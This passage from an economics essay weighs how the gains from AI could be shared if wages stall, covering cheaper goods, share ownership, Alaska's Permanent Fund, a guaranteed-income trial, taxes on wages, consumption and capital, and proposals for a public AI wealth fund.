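If Acemoglu's estimate proves right, AI will add little to the case for capitalism. Competing companies would have invented a remarkable technology and spent hundreds of billions of dollars a year on it for a gain of less than 1%. Defenders of capitalism could still cite steam and electricity, but they would have to explain why companies seeking profit spent so heavily on AI for such a small gain.

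The market account would gain the most support if wages rose because of bottlenecks in automation. Employers would be competing for scarce workers and would raise pay even for those without a union. Acemoglu and Johnson doubt that markets spread gains without organised pressure, so this outcome would be more surprising on their view than on Gramm and Solon's. It would also be partly luck, since it would depend on machines being unable to do certain jobs.

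If output soared while real wages stood still, capitalism would have delivered the growth in production that its defenders promise, but not the growth in ordinary incomes. Cheaper goods would not change this conclusion, because real wages already take prices into account. Free services might improve people's lives in ways that real wages don't measure, but most of the new wealth would belong to people who already owned capital.

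Falling wages would refute the claim that markets are enough, but not the historical claim that markets helped to make people richer after 1800. Employers shared those gains partly because they needed workers, so wages could fall if that need disappeared. Gramm and Solon would then be wrong to treat the past as the only guide to the future, because they are extrapolating from two centuries in which labour was always scarce.

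Most people live in countries with far less capital per person than the United States. If Trammell and Patel are right about the end of catch-up growth, those countries could fall further behind even while American owners of capital enjoyed abundance. The claim that capitalism is the main engine of human improvement would then be hardest to defend in the places where the most people still need better lives.

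## How people could share the gains if wages no longer carry them

In some forecasts, AI makes the economy far richer while wages stall or fall. People who own little capital would then need another way to get a share. The five main routes already exist on some scale.

| Route | Who pays | Who receives | Where it breaks down |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lower prices | Firms that pass on savings they could have kept | Buyers | Sellers without rivals keep prices high, and people without an income can't buy |
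| Wider share ownership | Savers, or a government that gives shares away | Shareholders | People who are short of money sell early |
| Public investment fund | Whoever gives up the assets in the fund | Residents | Politicians spend the income on other things |
| Taxes that pay for cash transfers | Owners of capital, or consumers | Everyone, or people on low incomes | Investment falls or moves abroad |
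| Public services | Taxpayers | People who use the services | Costs rise, and quality depends on the government |

### Lower prices and wider ownership

People could share the gains through lower prices, which need no new law where firms compete. Suppose a family spends $40,000 a year, including $10,000 on things like software and tax advice. If AI halves those prices, the family saves $5,000 a year. But rent depends partly on the price of land, and AI can't make more land. A $5,000 rise in the family's annual rent would wipe out the saving. If a parent lost a $50,000 job, the saving would replace only a tenth of the pay.

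Owning shares would help more, but most people own too few. In 2024, the highest-income fifth of American households averaged about $10,200 in interest, dividends, rent and other property income, and the middle fifth averaged about $1,300, according to government survey figures cited in *Why the Permanent Fund Dividend is an important part of Alaska's response* (Keithley, 2026).

A 2025 federal law puts $1,000 in an investment account for each American child born from 2025 to 2028. If the money grew by 5% a year after inflation, it would be worth about $2,400 when the child turned 18, far too little to live on. Larger gifts of shares could still leave ownership concentrated if many people sold them. In 1992 Russia gave its citizens vouchers to exchange for shares in state companies. Many people sold theirs cheaply during a severe inflation, and a small group ended up controlling much of the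 country's industry.

### The Alaska Permanent Fund

A public fund avoids that problem because nobody can sell their share of it. The best-known example is Alaska's Permanent Fund. Voters created it in the 1970s to save and invest part of the state's oil royalties, after legislators had quickly spent an oil windfall of nearly $900 million. It started with $734,000 and now holds $91.9 billion, according to Alaska News' *Permanent Fund sends $3.8 billion to the state* (2026).

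The Alaska Permanent Fund has paid a yearly dividend to nearly every state resident, including children, since 1982. The Alaska Permanent Fund Dividend Division's *2026 PFD Amount* (2026) lists the 2026 payment as $1,200, including $200 for energy costs. A family of four receives $4,800.

Critics of such payments worry that people will stop working. Jones and Marinescu (2022), in *The Labor Market Impacts of Universal and Permanent Cash Transfers*, tested this by comparing Alaska with a weighted mix of other states that resembled it before the dividend began. They found no effect on the share of Alaskans with a job, but the share working part-time rose by 1.8 percentage points.

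From studies of lottery winners, they calculated that the extra income alone should have cut employment by about 1.7 percentage points. They think the dividend also created jobs, because Alaskans spent it in local shops and restaurants. Their evidence is indirect, and a national payment might not have the same effect. Alaska's dividend comes from oil and worldwide investments, so it brings in money from outside the state. If Americans funded a payment through their own taxes, some people would spend more and others less.

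### A thousand dollars a month

OpenResearch, a nonprofit backed by OpenAI's Sam Altman, organised a recent American trial of a much bigger sum. The University of Toronto's *Eva Vivalt leads landmark basic income study* reports that OpenAI provided $24 million of the almost $40 million in payments, and that Altman thinks AI may make some form of basic income necessary.

*The Employment Effects of a Guaranteed Income* (Vivalt, Rhodes and colleagues, 2024) followed 3,000 people aged 21 to 40 in Texas and Illinois, with an average household income of about $29,900. A randomly chosen 1,000 of them received $1,000 a month for three years, with no conditions. The other 2,000 received $50 a month as a comparison group.

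People who received $1,000 worked one to two hours a week less than the comparison group, and their partners cut back by about as much. Recipients were 4.1 percentage points less likely to have a job, and their own income, excluding the payments, was about $1,800 a year lower. They used the extra time mostly for leisure and didn't find better jobs or start significantly more businesses. They reported being happier in the first year, but the difference then disappeared.

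The payments did raise living standards. OpenResearch's *Key Findings* (2024) reports that recipients spent $310 more a month, including $67 more on food, $52 on rent and $50 on transport. They also spent $22 more on helping other people, a rise of about a quarter.

Those figures don't account for much of the money. The two groups' payments differed by $950 a month. Vivalt and colleagues estimate that households earned 28 cents less for each dollar received, or about $270 a month. Subtracting that and the $310 of spending leaves about $370. Recipients built up little or no extra savings, so they probably spent most of that too and forgot to report it, as people often do in surveys.

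The trial is a limited guide to a permanent national payment. Recipients knew the money would stop after three years. The trial also began before COVID vaccines were widely available, and the University of Chicago Urban Labs warns that this timing may have affected how people behaved. Employers also wanted workers at the time. If AI could do most jobs, an hour less of human work would reduce output very little, and the drop in employment would be a weaker objection to paying people.

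### Cash or public services

Cash payments compete with public services for the same money. Alaska's Permanent Fund sent $3.8 billion to the state in its latest financial year, about two-thirds of the revenue that legislators could spend freely. The 2025 dividend of $1,000 per person cost $685.3 million, according to the Juneau Empire's *Alaska’s 2025 Permanent Fund dividend will be $1,000* (2025), about half the cost of the state education department. The legislature sets the amount, and since 2020 it has approved larger dividends in election years than in other years.

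Keithley argues that cutting the dividend to fund the government hurts people with low and middle incomes most. A loss of $1,000 is 5% of a $20,000 income but only 0.5% of a $200,000 income. An income tax to pay for schools would be easier on the poor.

Services can do things that cash can't. No family can build a sewer with $1,000, and hospitals give the most care to the sickest people. Clean water and schooling did much to lengthen lives, often before incomes rose far. But services depend on competent governments, and nursing and teaching may become more expensive as the rest of the economy automates. A mixture makes sense, with cash for what people can choose and buy for themselves and services for what they must build together or insure against.

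### Taxes when wages shrink

Governments rely heavily on taxing wages, so their revenue could fall just as more people needed help. Korinek and Lockwood (2026), in *Public finance in the age of AI*, calculate the most that a wage tax could raise as a share of the economy's output:

maximum revenue / output = (1 − α) / (1 + ε(1 − α)).

Here α is capital's share of income, and ε measures how much people cut their working hours when their take-home pay falls. Tax revenue has a maximum because very high rates discourage so much work that they bring in less. The table uses ε = 0.5 for illustration.

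| Capital's share of income | Most a wage tax could raise, as a share of output | Tax rate needed |
|---|---|---|
| 40% | 46% | 77% |
| 70% | 26% | 87% |
| 90% | 10% | 95% |

American taxes of all kinds raise about 25% of GDP. If capital's share of income reached 70%, a wage tax would have to take 87% of pay to raise about as much relative to GDP. Revenue in dollars might still grow if AI made the economy much larger, but so might the cost of supporting people without work.

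Korinek and Lockwood would rely more on taxing consumption. Owners of capital pay a consumption tax when they spend their money, but it doesn't reduce their return on saving. Suppose someone can spend $100 now or invest it at 5% and spend $105 next year. With a 25% sales tax, the money buys $80 worth of goods now or $84 worth next year, so waiting still brings 5% more. A 40% tax on investment income would leave only $103 next year, a gain of just 3%.

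A consumption tax can help the poor if everyone gets an equal share of the revenue. Suppose one person buys goods worth $20,000 and another buys goods worth $200,000. At a 25% rate, the first pays $5,000 in tax and the second pays $50,000. If each then receives half the revenue, $27,500, the first gains $22,500 and the second loses the same amount.

A consumption tax fails if people evade it or make more for themselves at home instead of buying it. It also collects little from billionaires who reinvest nearly everything. If AI systems eventually controlled most capital and spent little on human needs, Korinek and Lockwood would tax the capital directly. In their simplest model, the best rate is about 4% a year, which equals a common estimate of the rate at which people discount the future.

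Their distinction between consumption and investment also helps sort out proposals for taxing AI. They would tax a chatbot subscription bought for personal use, but not the chips a company buys to produce more. In May 2025 Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, suggested a "token tax" that might send 3% of AI companies' revenue to the government for redistribution. A 3% tax on Anthropic's revenue in the first nine months of 2026 would have raised about $1 billion, or $3 per American. AI companies would have to become many times larger before such a tax could support anyone.

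### What a tax on capital could pay

A tax on all capital income would raise much more. Assume a country of 340 million people with a national income of $30 trillion, roughly the size of the United States. Capital's share is 40%, and the government shares out the revenue from a new 20% tax on capital income equally:

payment per person = national income × capital share × tax rate / population

= $30 trillion × 0.40 × 0.20 / 340 million ≈ $7,100 a year.

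Now suppose AI doubles national income and capital's share rises to 70%. Workers' total pay stays at $18 trillion, which was 60% of $30 trillion and is now 30% of $60 trillion. All the growth goes to owners, but the same tax now pays about $24,700 per person.

Paying everyone $12,000 a year, the amount used in the OpenResearch trial, would take a 34% tax in the first economy and a little under 10% in the second. Growth greatly lowers the tax rate needed to fund the same payment, even if wages don't rise.

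If the tax discouraged investment and capital income fell by a tenth, the $24,700 payment would fall to about $22,200. Equal payments also wouldn't match individual losses. A single person who lost an $80,000 job would be about $55,000 a year worse off, while a couple with two children would receive nearly $99,000.

### Proposals for a public stake in AI

In June 2026 Senator Bernie Sanders introduced a bill to give the American public half the stock of the major AI companies through a sovereign wealth fund, which he values at $7 trillion. Roll Call's *Sovereign wealth fund tax on AI companies unveiled by Sanders* (2026) reports that the fund would pay dividends and provide money for housing and other public needs.

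Even a fund of that size would not replace wages. If it paid out 4% a year, about the rate at which Alaska's fund sends money to the state, it would provide $280 billion, or roughly $820 per American. That is less than Alaskans already receive, and any money spent on housing would reduce the payment.

The idea has support beyond the left. *Who Gets the AI Money?* (Hembree 2026) reports that President Trump also wants the public to get a share of the boom. Most Americans polled in July wanted AI companies to hand over half their stock (Tilo 2026, *AI wealth fund proposal wins major support as corporate trust collapses*). In Britain, the Labour MP Liam Byrne has proposed a National AI Dividend Fund that would help build AI infrastructure and share the returns (Byrne 2026, *A Piece of the Machine*).

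Korinek and Lockwood see public shareholdings as insurance. The shares should become valuable if AI replaces workers, just as revenue from wage taxes dwindles. If AI disappoints, the shares will earn little, but most people will still have their wages. Private companies could also promise in advance to share unusually large profits, but such promises would be voluntary and depend on the companies' willingness to keep them.

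Zuckerman (2026), in *Should Trump set up an AI sovereign wealth fund?*, suspects that OpenAI and Anthropic hope for protection against regulation, Chinese competition and weak profits. If he is right, the public could share the companies' losses.

### Investment, capital flight and political power

Taxing successful AI companies could stop investors from taking risks. The $10 billion model described earlier, with its 30% chance of earning $50 billion, has an expected profit of $5 billion. If the government takes half of the $40 billion profit when the model succeeds but offers nothing when it fails, the company can expect to lose $1 billion and won't build it. If the government also refunds half of any loss, the expected profit is $2.5 billion and the project is still worthwhile.

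Refunding an AI company's losses would be hard to defend to voters. Korinek and Lockwood suggest aiming taxes at profits beyond what a company needs to justify investing, such as monopoly profits, so that the company would still invest. But tax officials would struggle to tell monopoly profit from a fair reward for taking a risk. If the government took half of the companies' stock, the investments they have already made would remain, but new investors would wonder whether it might do so again.

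Owners might also move their money abroad. Alaska could tax its oil because nobody could move the oil field, but AI companies can build data centres in other countries. Cameron (2026), in *Silicon Valley Socialism*, objects that technology companies differ greatly from the industries that usually fund such schemes. Consumption taxes answer this objection well, because a government can tax AI services where the customer lives, even if the company is foreign. Taxes on profits need more cooperation between countries. About 140 countries backed a minimum corporate tax of 15% in 2021, but in January 2026 they agreed to exempt American multinationals from its main parts.

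The political objection is harder to answer. Kimball (2026), in *Bernie Sanders wants the government to own AI companies*, warns that Sanders's plan would give the government control of AI companies and a reason never to let them fail. Non-voting shares would address the concern about control, but a government whose voters depended on AI dividends would still have a reason to rescue the companies. It might also protect them from competitors and relax safety rules. Norway reduces this conflict by investing its oil money abroad, mostly in small stakes in thousands of companies. An American fund could likewise buy small stakes in many companies instead of half of a few.

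Leaving ownership with a small group also concentrates political power. Workers can strike because employers need them, but people who live on transfers would have only their votes to use if owners persuaded politicians to cut the payments. Owning shares would give people more security than a payment that legislators set each year.

### Who deserves the credit

If transfers did spread the gains from AI, a defender of capitalism could say that markets had made the transfers affordable. In the worked example, paying everyone $12,000 required a tax of 34% before the growth and less than 10% after it. A critic could reply that without the tax, someone with no job and no capital would have received nothing, however rich the country became.

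Both sides are right. In the example, a person with no job and no capital gets no cash income from growth alone, $7,100 from the tax alone, and $24,700 from the two together. The additional $17,600 requires both growth and the tax, so both sides can claim it and could go on arguing. Even the first $7,100 depends partly on private firms, because it comes from taxing an economy they helped to build.

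*The time has come to reclaim what was stolen from us* (Hale, 2026) quotes Sanders as saying that the public should take back what is already its own. He rejects the idea that the payments would be a gift from markets. He has a point, because public money paid for much of the early research and companies trained their models on text that millions of people wrote, but neither fact shows that half is the right share.

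American child poverty shows more clearly what distribution can do when the economic system stays the same. By the Census Bureau's measure that counts taxes and benefits, 5.2% of children were poor in 2021, when Congress paid most families up to $3,600 per child on top of other pandemic aid. The rate rose to 12.4% in 2022, after the payments ended. Inflation explains some of the increase, but companies and markets had changed far less than the benefits had. The critic can cite the children whom the payments kept out of poverty, though the defender can reply that a poor country could not have afforded the payments.

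Markets deserve more credit when they spread the gains as well as produce them. After Engels' pause, British employers raised wages as output grew, so most workers benefited without needing a transfer. Governments have still had to adapt to major economic changes. In *Discussion of Anton Korinek and Lee Lockwood*, Weinzierl (2025) lists the welfare state, the modern income tax and value-added tax among governments' responses, and says that some came late.

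If AI meant that wages no longer rose with output, defenders of capitalism could still credit markets with producing the wealth. To credit capitalism with spreading it as well, they would have to show that capitalist countries reliably use taxes and transfers to share it. Nearly every rich market economy has a welfare state, which is some evidence that they do. But welfare states differ greatly in size between countries with similar markets, so much of the credit for them belongs to voters and the governments they elect.
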